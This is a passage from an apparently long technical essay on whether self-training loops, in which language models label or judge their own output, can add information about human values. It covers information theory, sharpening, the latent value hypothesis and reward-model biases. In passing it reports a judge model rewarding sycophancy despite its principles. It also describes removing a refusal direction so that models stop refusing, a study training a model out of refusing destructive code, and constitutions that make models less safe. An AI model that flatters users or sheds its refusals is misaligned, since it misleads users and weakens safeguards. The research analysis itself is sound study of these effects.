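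Filters and stopping rules add less outside information. A filter is part of the loop when the model applies it to its own output, but not when people or another company's model apply it. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training, which can add only a little information. Picking one of eight saved versions, for instance, adds at most three bits. Feedback from users adds much more, since each complaint is direct evidence of what somebody values.

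Other outside signals add information about something other than people, as a proof checker does about mathematics. In *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026), Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues put a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a simulated computer network and trained it only on those of its own programs that freed up storage space, plus some older human-written text to prevent forgetting. In the main line of models, the space gained per run rose from about 3.7 gigabytes with the first version to 23.8 with the thirteenth. No person labelled anything, but the loop was open because the network determined which programs survived, which added information about file systems. The researchers included one challenge partly to see how long the model would take to unlearn its refusal to write potentially destructive code. They evidently expected selection for storage space to change a value-laden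 habit, although storage space contains no information about what people value.

A loop that is almost closed can behave quite differently from one that is fully closed. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes its own distribution with a fixed outside one in every round. If the outside share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the model still converges on the outside distribution even though the share shrinks towards zero, and only 1% of the original gap is left after 99 rounds. If the share is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth and so on, at least half of the gap always remains. Convergence depends on the accumulated influence of the outside data, not on its share in any one round.

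Few practical loops are therefore strictly closed. This weakens the argument, but a defender can restate it for open loops by saying that any new information about human values came from outside the loop and not from the labelling.

### What happens when models train on their own output

Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment to separate the effect of outside information from that of a learner's agreement with itself. From a set of 11,250 short programs that each generate a sequence of ones and zeros, they chose 48. A learner received the first eight digits of a sequence, then one more in each of 14 cycles. In the closed version, the learner's current best guess at the program supplied the new digit. In a second version, the true program supplied a digit at a random position, and in a third it supplied the digit the learner was least certain of.

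| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Programs identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own guess | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| The true program, random position | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| The true program, most uncertain position | 1.000 | 100% |

All three learners agreed perfectly with the digits they had accepted, so internal consistency didn't show which one was improving. The result is close to what we would expect from arithmetic alone, because singling out one of 11,250 equally likely programs takes about 13.5 bits, which is more than eight true digits can supply but less than 22 can. The experiment illustrates the theorem clearly, but it involved no language models and no values.

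Wang and colleagues measured how much new material each round of a language model loop brings. They fitted a small model to the text of one round and checked how much worse it predicted the text of the next. They proved that this gap shrinks from round to round if the loop contracts, meaning that successive rounds differ less and less and the change in variety doesn't grow. The proof assumes contraction, and they argue that closed loops satisfy this assumption because a model that trains only on its own output gradually narrows what it can produce.

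Their experiments show such a narrowing. In a 15-round run on mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the last. The number of different correct solutions it found in eight attempts at each problem dropped from 2.6 to 1.4 in the same period. Performance under five other self-training methods also rose, levelled off and declined. But the researchers checked the model's answers against the true ones in the 15-round run, so the loop wasn't closed, and a lack of outside information can't fully explain the decline. The measured gain also differs from mutual information. It tracks how new the text is compared with the previous round, and a model can write familiar text without losing any of its knowledge of people or mathematics.

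Training on self-made labels can push a model towards the right answer to a question even when its own label for that question is wrong. This contradicts a popular version of the closed-loop view, which goes further than the theorem and holds that a self-made label can only return what the model would already have answered to that question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested this with majority voting, in which a model answers a question 16 times and treats its most common answer as correct. In the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most common answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimate that training on the whole batch still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. All questions share the same weights, and at practical batch sizes a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change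 in how the model answers it. The rest comes from other questions, on many of which the vote was right.

This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which limits the model as a whole, not each question. The model already contained the information, and training spread it across questions. Whether computation can make such information usable is a separate question. Training on the true answers still produced better results.

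The same study suggests why a judge's values may affect the update differently from its factual mistakes. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, the direction of the update didn't change, because unrelated errors cancel. When they flipped the same share by a rule that applied to every question, marking down the longest correct answers and marking up the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed the right way. Values come up across many prompts, so a judge's slight preference for deference or caution acts like that rule, and larger batches won't average it out.

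### Information about human values and value content

The limit in this argument is set by the whole starting state, and the seed is only a small part of that. Kim and colleagues used 2,000 seed labels, each recording one of two possible winners, so the labels themselves contain at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. A pretraining corpus contains laws, novels, sermons, advice columns and quarrels, all of which are evidence about what people value. A loop could therefore express many values that its seed labels didn't cover without coming near the limit.

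The bound also limits only how much an observer could learn about people by studying the model, not which tendencies the model has or how strong they are. In the example of accuracy and deference, hard labels turned a slight lean towards deference into a strong preference. Yet the final weight on deference carries exactly as much information about V as the starting weight did, because a higher starting weight always leads to a higher final one.

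Mutual information also does not measure direction. A judge that always picked the answer people like less would carry as much information about V as one that always picked the answer they prefer, because anyone who knew about the reversal could infer people's preferences from its verdicts. A closed loop could therefore turn the accurate judge into the reversed one and still satisfy the inequality.

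Chance can even create a preference that carries no information about anyone. Suppose a model is equally likely to defer to an expert or to question the expert, whatever the subject. In each round it draws ten answers and adopts the proportions it sees. Zenil and colleagues show that in such a process the probability that two randomly drawn answers differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round, where N is the number of draws per round. With ten draws, it falls from 50% to about 6% after 20 rounds. By then the model nearly always defers or nearly always questions, and each outcome was equally likely from the start, regardless of what people value. Chance has given the model a stable tendency across many prompts, which is value content. The calculation describes bare resampling, not neural network training, but it shows that value content can appear without any gain in information about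 V.

An example that Li and colleagues offer in support of the closed-loop view shows the same gap. They trained a judge to check whether answers met requirements such as brevity or a particular format. In one variant, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and they repeatedly trained it on its own earlier output while keeping the answers under evaluation the same. The judge accepted fewer answers each time and ended up rejecting nearly all of them, though they give no figures. Li and colleagues regard this as the decline that the inequality predicts, but the inequality implies only that the judge won't learn more about the real requirements. A judge that drifted towards accepting everything would have been equally consistent with the inequality. Applying the example to preference labels also requires some care, because a judge that lowers all its scores equally still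 picks the same winners. Growing severity therefore matters only if the judge's criteria shift too, which Li and colleagues believe happened.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that sycophancy affected a model's rankings even though the principles it was given discourage it. A model from the Gemma family compared answers under Claude's constitution, and the researchers fitted a reward model with explicit, readable criteria to its choices. The reward model gave a positive weight to sycophancy, such as rating a text more highly after the user says they like it. This tendency probably came from Gemma's earlier training, so it would be new relative to the principles but not to the starting state.

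Defenders of the closed-loop view can reply to all these cases that a tendency carrying no information about V is an error and shouldn't be called a value gained. A compass needle rusted in place also points steadily in one direction, but it doesn't show where north is. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build this view into their definitions. They represent human values as an ideal distribution over texts, measure safety by how far a model's distribution lies from it, and count every departure as a loss. They then apply the data processing inequality to this ideal and conclude that isolated groups of self-training models inevitably become less safe.

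The inequality alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it rules out a gain in information but doesn't require a loss. To reach it, Wang and colleagues assume that when a round's training sample contains neither a kind of safe answer nor anything similar, that kind of answer loses a fixed share of its probability on average, apart from a small correction. Distance from the ideal can also change independently of mutual information. A model that already represented what people value but acted on it only half the time could move closer to the ideal by learning to act on it consistently, without gaining any information.

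In their experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got somewhat worse over 20 rounds of self-training. The average harmfulness of its answers to attack prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale in one type of loop and by less in another, and truthfulness fell in both. Both loops were isolated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of isolation from the effect of further training.

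For a developer who wants a model to reflect what people value, the reply is right. The developer has no reason to trust a preference that would have emerged whatever people wanted, however consistently the model holds it. But even if the preference is called an error, the model still ranks answers by it, trains on those rankings and acts on the result. People also have values that carry no information about what anyone else wants, such as a private love of ceremony, and these still count as values. A defender who classes the model's tendencies of this kind as errors concedes that a closed loop can add such errors. The claim that the loop's labels only rearrange their inputs then holds for what an observer can learn about people from the model, but not for what the model prefers.

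## Whether computation can make information newly usable

The limit on a closed loop's information about human values applies to everything an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. Real observers have much less computing power, and a user waiting for an answer gets no benefit from something the model would need a year to calculate from its weights. Processing data can increase what an observer with limited computing power can learn from it, and self-labelling might be processing of this kind.

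### Encrypted messages and usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use, for example every rule that runs within a second. They call the set V and their measure predictive V-information. Since V already stands for human values, let F stand for the set of rules instead. The observer's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the average surprise under the best available rule:

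H_F(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) over all rules f in F

The usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers this uncertainty:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X)

If F contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an army is equally likely to attack tomorrow or to wait, and an analyst intercepts its orders, encrypted with RSA. The analyst can read plain text but can't break codes, so the odds still look 50:50 and the usable information is zero. Once a computer decrypts the message, the analyst knows the plan, and the usable information is one bit. The mutual information was one bit all along. Even the secret key adds nothing to it, because the public key already determines the secret key, although calculating it is impractical.

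Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but the inequality still holds for mutual information. If F includes a rule that ignores X and gives the true probabilities of Y, then H_F(Y) equals H(Y). Since no rule can bring H_F(Y | X) below H(Y | X), usable information can't exceed mutual information. Computation can therefore bring an observer closer to the limit on a closed loop, but it can't raise that limit.

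How much closer depends on the observer. An analyst who can already break RSA learns nothing new from decryption, so anyone who claims that a loop created usable information has to specify the observer. In self-labelling, the natural observer is someone who reads a single answer from the policy without seeing the many samples and verdicts used to train it.

### Learnable structure from a simple rule

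Usable information is always about some chosen Y. In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of how much structure a limited observer can learn from data without choosing a target in advance. Consider all programs P that can assign a probability to the data X within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

length of P in bits + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

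Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits needed to describe the data given that program.

This division counts noise as entropy. For a million coin flips, the best program assigns every sequence the same probability. That program takes only a few bits, so epiplexity is close to zero, and the million unpredictable bits all count as entropy. A short program produces the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, but no fast program can tell that output from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that it also has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity.

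They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off, to show that a deterministic process can create structure. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, ran each rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They estimated epiplexity from the training runs, since a large and sustained fall in prediction error means a model has absorbed a lot of structure.

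Under rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could find no pattern in the output. Under rule 54, they kept improving as computing power increased, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and took the same computation to run. An observer with unlimited computing power would need only the rule and the first row, but one with limited power benefits from learning the patterns the rule produces. AlphaZero is a more familiar example. It learned chess from the rules alone by playing itself, and although its training program is short, its weights hold megabytes of information about openings and tactics.

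A closed loop can therefore produce labels with more learnable structure than a limited observer could find in the loop's starting state. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. An elaborate, consistent prejudice in the judge would add epiplexity to the labels just as a sound moral theory would.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

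To produce useful structure, the loop needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, proposed that the model itself can provide this, because it is often better at checking answers than at finding them. A model can compute the probability it gives to a particular answer in one pass, but finding the answer with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Training on the model's own judgments does some of that search in advance and stores the result in the weights.

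They call this sharpening. Let the self-reward be any score the model gives an answer without outside help, and let y\*(x) be the highest-scoring answer to question x. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y\*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. The definition allows the score to come from a prompted judge, but the theorems use the answer's log-probability under the starting model π₀, which Fu and colleagues also used in place of a judge.

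Success depends on coverage, which they measure with

C = the average over questions of 1 / π₀(y\*(x) | x)

If the starting model gives its top-rated answer a probability of 1 in 20 on every question, C is 20. If the probability is 1 in 2 on half the questions and 1 in 1,000 on the rest, C is 501, so a few questions with very low probabilities can dominate C. The main result covers a procedure that draws N answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest score, and fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept. Given enough questions and a model able to represent the result, this produces a sharpened model when N is roughly C/ε. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and evaluates their probabilities needs samples in proportion to C.

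Huang and colleagues prove that the coverage condition has an exception for a simple class of models. A reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unlikely answers doesn't need good coverage if the answers share enough structure for it to infer the scores of those it hasn't tried.

In their experiments, training Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-Mini model on the most likely of 50 answers improved its accuracy by 19% on competition mathematics but only 2% on school-level word problems, relative to the original model's standard output. The method worked because correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. It could fail when the starting model was poor, or when the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

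Later work narrowed this explanation. Copying its own samples exactly leaves a model unchanged on average, so sharpening must come from what the loop does to the samples. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) found that models grew more confident mainly because they trained on each answer twice, and partly because the sampling cut off unlikely words.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used reinforcement learning to push models towards the answers to which the starting model assigned the highest probability. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 63.5% on a mathematics test with early stopping, but fell to 19.6% by the end of training, because short answers have higher probabilities and the model drifted towards them. With a reward for correct answers, it reached 66.9% and stayed there. Optimising a self-reward too hard can therefore destroy the link with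 answer quality that made the reward useful.

Sharpening with a prompted judge can change behaviour more than "making likely answers likelier" suggests. The judge may give its highest score to an answer that the policy produces only 1% of the time, and training can make that the usual answer. The policy then behaves quite differently, even though the judge still scores answers the same way.

### When the gap between solver and verifier closes

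If a loop runs on the gap between checking and finding, it should slow down as the gap closes. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this into equations. Their solver is the model writing one answer, and their verifier is the same model choosing the best of several. U_s and U_v are the model's average uncertainty about the answers that each produces, so lower values are better. Both fall at a rate that depends on the gap G = U_s − U_v:

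dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b), dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b), with α > β

Here k and b describe how strongly the gap drives improvement. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so the gap shrinks exponentially and both settle at a limit. Suppose b is zero, α is twice β, and uncertainty starts at 1.0 for the solver and 0.8 for the verifier. The solver's uncertainty then falls by 0.4 while the verifier's falls by 0.2, and improvement stops when they meet at 0.6. With a better verifier whose uncertainty started at 0.7, the two would meet at 0.4.

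Exponential curves closely fitted the measured uncertainties of a small Phi model over ten passes of training (R² above 0.9). The model's accuracy on the competition mathematics questions in its training set rose from 30% to 45%. Replacing some of the selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, raised accuracy by about another percentage point, and adding them early rather than late made little difference.

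The equations describe the curves but do not explain them, and the measure is biased in the verifier's favor. Sun and colleagues discard answers that the model scores poorly and then pick the one it is least uncertain about, so the chosen answers will tend to have lower uncertainty whether or not they are better. In mathematics, accuracy also rose, which shows that confidence and quality improved together. But the equations do not require this, and a model growing more certain of a mistaken view could follow the same curve.

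A judge also needs some competence before its verdicts help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained Google's Gemma models on their own verdicts about logic puzzles. Accuracy barely improved for the 1-billion-parameter model, from 7.8% to 8.4%, but rose by 31% in relative terms for the 4-billion-parameter model. The paper puts the threshold for this task at a starting accuracy of about 30%, below which the preference pairs contain too many errors for the model to learn much from them.

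### Amplifying without compounding

When a model's accuracy improves, it may be solving new problems, or more reliably solving those it could already solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two with pass@K, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts at a problem succeeds. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time before training, and afterward solves the first 50% of the time and the second never. Its average pass@8 rises from 34% to 50%, but its average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%, because the original model would probably have solved both problems within 64 attempts.

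*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) applied this test to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote short programs for transforming text, such as reformatting names and dates. The model saw two examples of each transformation, and an interpreter checked its programs exactly against further examples. In each round, the model trained on its own programs that passed, without help from a stronger model. Strozzi counts the result as compounding if the gains accelerate or if the trained model exceeds what the original can reach in many attempts. The result counts as amplification if the gains slow down and the trained model stays below that level.

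| Tasks | Attempts | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The original model overtook the trained one at 64 attempts in all four independent training runs, on both sets of tasks. The average gain also fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones. By this test, self-training concentrated probability on solutions the model could already produce and lost some of the rarer ones.

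Two rounds on one small model can't establish a general law. Strozzi notes that the exact checker may have prevented compounding, since it rewards only correct programs that the model already writes and does not reward exploration. Models given prolonged reinforcement learning have reportedly solved problems that the starting model failed in every attempt.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. They first showed that chance can look like improvement. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested twice with 128 attempts per problem and no training in between, solved 7 of the 25 problems it had missed the first time. They therefore pooled 1,408 attempts per problem and selected 22 competition problems that the model had solved at most five times. Training on a larger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of these, while three forms of self-training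 improved results on at most 2. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems that the model had never solved.

Loss of coverage also occurs outside self-training. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their publicly released post-trained versions on tool-use tasks. By the paper's measure, post-training reduced the benefit of repeated attempts in 36 of 42 comparisons at 128 attempts. On a set of online shopping tasks, the share that Google's Gemma 4 31B never solved rose from 12% to 44% after post-training.

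### Verdicts that nothing outside the loop can check

All of these results depend on someone being able to mark an answer as correct, but the definition of sharpening doesn't require this. A model can put nearly all its probability on the answers it rates highest whether they are correct proofs or opinions about euthanasia. The mechanism therefore applies to values too, though it is less clear that the result counts as an improvement. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses when sharpening helps by checking whether a model gives correct answers higher probabilities than incorrect ones, which is possible only if there is a fact about which answers are correct.

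The gap in difficulty between checking an answer and finding one may also be smaller for values, or even reversed. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that finding an answer gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows, while checking still requires telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Similarly, a model may easily write one decent reply to a grieving user but have trouble judging which of two borderline replies is worse.

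*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that selecting creative work with an approximate judge raises expected quality without guaranteeing it. That is true only if the judge tends to favor better work. Self-improvement on checkable problems doesn't guarantee gains on other tasks either. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) tested two methods in which models set their own training problems. In creative writing, outputs from one method beat the untrained model's in 54% to 58% of comparisons, while outputs from the other won slightly less than half with a 4-billion-parameter model.

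Whether computation can help with values depends on what the judge has to work out. Suppose a model accepts the principle that it must never help anyone identify a patient. A hospital asks it to prepare a table for publication, removing the names but keeping the postcodes, birth dates and diagnoses. Most of its drafts approve the table because it contains no names. One draft includes the warning that a neighbour could recognise a patient, because very few people share a postcode and a birth date, and a rare diagnosis reduces the number of possible matches further.

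Here the judge can check arguments, as it does in mathematics. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that finding a sequence of deductions means searching among many possibilities, whereas checking one only requires following its steps. If the judge prefers the draft with the sound argument, training can teach the policy to notice the problem at once. The principle was there from the start, and whether its consequences count as new values is a matter of definition. But a user who reads one answer now gets a conclusion that previously took many drafts to find. Anyone who accepts the principle can also check the verdict, even if nobody does so during training.

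The coverage condition also applies. If one draft in 20 contains the argument, a set of four drafts, the number Yuan and colleagues used, will include it 19% of the time. If only one in 1,000 does, a set will include it 0.4% of the time, and the loop will mostly train on comparisons between drafts that all lack the argument.

Now suppose the principles require the model to keep patients' secrets and to prevent serious harm. A patient with a hereditary disease refuses to warn a sister who may have it too. The principles don't specify which duty takes priority, so no argument from them can settle the case, and the judge has nothing to check. Say the judge still gives a verdict, and favours telling the sister 60% of the time. The majority of 101 such verdicts will favour telling her about 98% of the time, and training on majority verdicts would make the policy favour telling her almost every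 time.

The extra computation has measured the judge's leaning more precisely. This creates usable information in the technical sense, because one answer now reveals a leaning that previously took many answers to detect. But the information is about the model, since the principles contained no ruling to extract. The leaning may reflect how people in the pretraining text resolved such conflicts. If so, the loop has brought out a custom the model absorbed rather than an implication of the principles it accepted.

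Sharpening also has a different drawback here. Before training, four in ten answers defended the patient's confidentiality, and afterwards hardly any did. Strozzi could weigh the loss of rare solutions against a higher success rate at eight attempts. When the principles leave a question open, there is no success rate to weigh against the loss, and the answers that disappear may be as defensible as those that remain.

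Many real cases mix the two kinds of question. The principle about identifying patients rules out a table that identifies them indirectly, but it may not determine how small a risk of recognition is tolerable. The tests for where a value came from, swapping base models and reversing the seed labels, could be adapted to tell the two kinds apart. If models that lean in opposite directions reach the same verdict from the same principles, the principles probably determine the verdict. If each model becomes more confident in its original leaning, the principles probably leave the question open. Reversing a principle should also reverse a verdict that follows from it, but may not reverse one that comes from a leaning the models share.

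## The view that self-made labels express values from pretraining

A model acting as a judge still favors some answers over others when its principles leave a question open. One explanation is pretraining, since a model can't predict large amounts of human writing well without learning what people praise and condemn. If so, most of the values in self-made labels were in the model before it judged anything, and a few thousand seed labels determine little of what those labels express.

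### The latent value hypothesis

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) states this view most precisely. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the general name for training on a model's verdicts. The paper starts from a puzzle. If a model could already tell which answers were harmful, it is odd that it wrote them, and if it couldn't, it should learn nothing from its own verdicts.

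Young's solution, the latent value hypothesis, is that a model can represent a value without acting on it. At each layer, a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Pretraining arranges these points so that a certain direction leads from, say, harmful answers to harmless ones. The model makes little use of that direction when it writes, because most of the text it learned to predict has nothing to do with harm. A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" makes the direction influence the judge's verdicts, and training on those verdicts makes it influence what the model writes. The sharpening account instead attributes self-improvement to the difficulty of finding answers that the model would rate highly.

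The paper reports no experiments of its own but cites several that are consistent with this view. In 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusals. Removing it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The direction already existed in base models before any safety training. This is good evidence that pretraining creates directions that later training can use. It is weaker evidence about values, because a direction that controls refusals may not represent harm.

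### A linear model of judging and writing

Let h be the list of numbers that represents a question and an answer together, and let h · v measure how far it lies along a direction v. Young makes three assumptions:

true safety of an answer = h · v\* + noise

log π₀(y|x) = h · w + a term that depends only on the question

P(the judge prefers A to B) = σ(h(A) · v_c − h(B) · v_c)

Here v\* is the direction of true safety, w is the direction that guides the model's writing, and v_c is the direction that constitution c activates in the judge. The noise covers whatever the representations leave out.

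The judge's formula is the Bradley-Terry model with h · v_c as the reward. Putting that reward into the DPO solution gives:

log π(y|x) = h · (w + v_c/β) + a term that depends only on the question

So training adds the judging direction to the writing direction, and a smaller β adds more of it. For a small step, the average safety of the model's answers changes by about

(1/β) × Cov(h · v\*, h · v_c)

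where Cov is the covariance across the answers the model writes. The labels make the model safer if safer answers tend to get higher scores from the judge. The judging direction doesn't have to match true safety better than the writing direction does, although the paper's abstract states the condition that way.

A close match between v_c and v\* isn't always enough either. Suppose the judge's score is 0.95 × safety + 0.31 × detail. If safety and detail vary independently, training on the labels improves safety. But the model's most detailed answers may tend to be its most dangerous. If the correlation between detail and safety is −0.8, and detail has a standard deviation of 5 while safety has a standard deviation of 1, the covariance between the score and safety is 0.95 − 0.31 × 4 = −0.29. Training on the labels then makes the model less safe, even though the judge weights safety three times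 as heavily as detail.

Young also derives a ceiling on how much a constitution can improve safety. Let ρ be the correlation between an answer's true safety and the part of it that the representations capture. When the judge picks the better of two answers, even the best possible constitution achieves only a fraction ρ of a perfect judge's improvement. With ρ at 0.8, the chosen answer is on average 0.45 standard deviations safer than a random one, against 0.56 for a perfect judge, and more labels won't make up the difference. If larger models represent values better, their ceiling is higher. Young cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which alignment quality fell by 4% when a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 did the labelling, and by another 11% with the smallest version. This is consistent with a higher ceiling for larger models, but they are also better at following labelling instructions,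 and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

To show that judging draws on values more than writing does, Young assumes that the constitution activates a direction almost identical to v\*. This is the step that most needs explaining, but the paper doesn't model how a prompt activates a direction. Its equations therefore can't be used to predict from a constitution's wording which direction the judge will use.

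### A good constitution and a harmful one

Young illustrates the equations with a two-dimensional example. The first dimension is safety and the second is everything else, so v\* is (1, 0). The base model's writing direction, (0.1, 0.995), has almost no safety component. A good constitution activates (0.95, 0.31) in the judge, and a harmful one activates (−0.8, 0.6). With β at 1, training adds one of these to the writing direction.

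| | Writing direction | Match with safety (from −1 to 1) | Odds of writing the safer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.10 | 1.1 to 1 |
| After the good constitution | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.63 | 2.9 to 1 |
| After the harmful constitution | (−0.7, 1.595) | −0.40 | 1 to 2 |

The last column applies the writing equation to two answers that differ only by one unit of safety. The same base model becomes clearly safer or clearly more dangerous depending on the text in the judge's prompt.

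Even training with the good constitution has the side effect of raising the second coordinate from 0.995 to 1.305, because the constitution's direction includes 0.31 of the second dimension. If the second dimension were formality, the model would favour formal answers more strongly, although neither the seed nor the constitution mentions formality. The preference would come from the way pretraining had linked formality with safety.

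Young argues that harmful constitutions must exist because pretraining text contains antisocial norms as well as decent ones. The proof assumes that some prompt can activate the antisocial directions, which is plausible but not certain. Such a prompt needn't look malicious. Young suggests that principles recommending authenticity or "not being preachy" might activate them, but nobody has yet tested this conjecture.

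### Values with a right amount, and values that conflict

Real values may not lie along straight lines, and there may be more than one of them, so Young relaxes both assumptions. If true safety is some curved function of h, labels still help whenever safer answers get higher scores on average. The account fails for qualities that have a right amount, such as assertiveness, formality or level of detail. Suppose the ideal assertiveness is 5 and the model's answers average 3. A judge that rewards assertiveness improves the model at first, but makes it worse once the average passes 5. A judge that scores along a line can't represent the right amount, so over many rounds it would keep rewarding more assertiveness.

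Young gives each value its own direction. If helpfulness and harmlessness are 60° apart, a constitution improves both when its direction falls within a 120° wedge. If they are 120° apart, the wedge narrows to 60°, and if they are exactly opposed, it disappears. Three or more values can conflict even when every pair is compatible. For example, three directions in a plane at 120° to one another cancel out, so anything that improves two of the values harms the third.

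Whoever writes the constitution then has to decide which value gives way, and Young concludes that this is a moral choice as well as a technical one. People also disagree about which direction should be called v\*. These are serious problems for the claim that self-labelling makes a model better. They matter less for the claim that the labels' content comes from pretraining, which requires only that the verdicts depend on tendencies already in the weights, good or bad.

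### Values that reward models inherit

If base models have values of their own, reward models built on different base models should differ even when trained on the same labels. Christian and colleagues found such a difference in the controlled training runs on Llama and Gemma, and also in ten of the highest-ranked open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma.

Each model scored single words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency, which covers individual goals (success, freedom, skill), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friends). For the best thing, the ten models split as the controlled models had, with Llama leaning towards agency and Gemma towards communion. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the models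 weren't just scoring some words higher whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized (about 0.4 standard deviations). Among the ten top-scoring words in the whole vocabulary, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The ten models also differ in size and training data, so this survey alone can't show that the base model is responsible. The controlled runs held the training data fixed but began from versions that already followed instructions, so the difference might have come from instruction tuning. However, the researchers found the same pattern in the probabilities that the purely pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma give to the same words. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom"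 and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the gap generally widened with model size.

As preference training narrowed the gap, the Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model came to score communion words such as "families" higher. Roughly 100,000 preference pairs reduced the difference between these two models but weren't enough for a Qwen-based model, which favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that developer's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write and may have preserved its values too.

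### What this implies for a small seed

A seed of 2,000 general-purpose pairs, like the one Kim and colleagues used, is 2% of 100,000 and would probably leave the base model's leanings nearly unchanged. The labels the model then generates would express those leanings on anything the seed didn't cover.

Changing a value doesn't necessarily take 100,000 preference pairs, however. General preference data rarely forces a choice between freedom and love, so most of those pairs probably had little effect on the difference. A small dataset aimed at one value can be far more effective. To check their measuring method, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 360 examples that answered questions about the best thing in the world with a word such as "obedience" or "hierarchy". After 50 passes through the examples, the model answered every held-out question with one of the ten trained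 words. Those questions closely resembled the training ones, so the result shows a change in what the model said was best, but not necessarily a broad change in its values. Still, it suggests that the number of seed labels matters less than whether any of them concern the value in question.

A more basic caution is that all these reward models learned from labels supplied by people or other models. In a self-labelling loop, an inherited lean would affect the labels as well as how the model learns from them, so it would probably last at least as long as it does with outside labels, though Christian and colleagues didn't test this.

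The effect should also depend on how the model makes its labels. A prompted judge can apply its pretrained leanings directly. Kim and colleagues used an implicit reward, which compares the policy with a reference model, so any leaning the two share equally cancels out. Pretraining can then affect the labels only through how the model generalises from its seed data, as when training on one value also shifts another.

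### Labels chosen to predict one another

A method with no seed labels gives a cleaner test, because any values in its labels must come from the model or the task description. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed such a method and named it internal coherence maximization. They give a pretrained model a set of claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and search for the true-or-false labels that maximise

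α × (sum over all claims of log P(its label | the claim and all the other labelled claims)) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, as it can when all the labels follow an idea it recognises. The constant α sets the weight of this part. The second part rules out labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Without this rule, the search on preference data nearly always gave every claim the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

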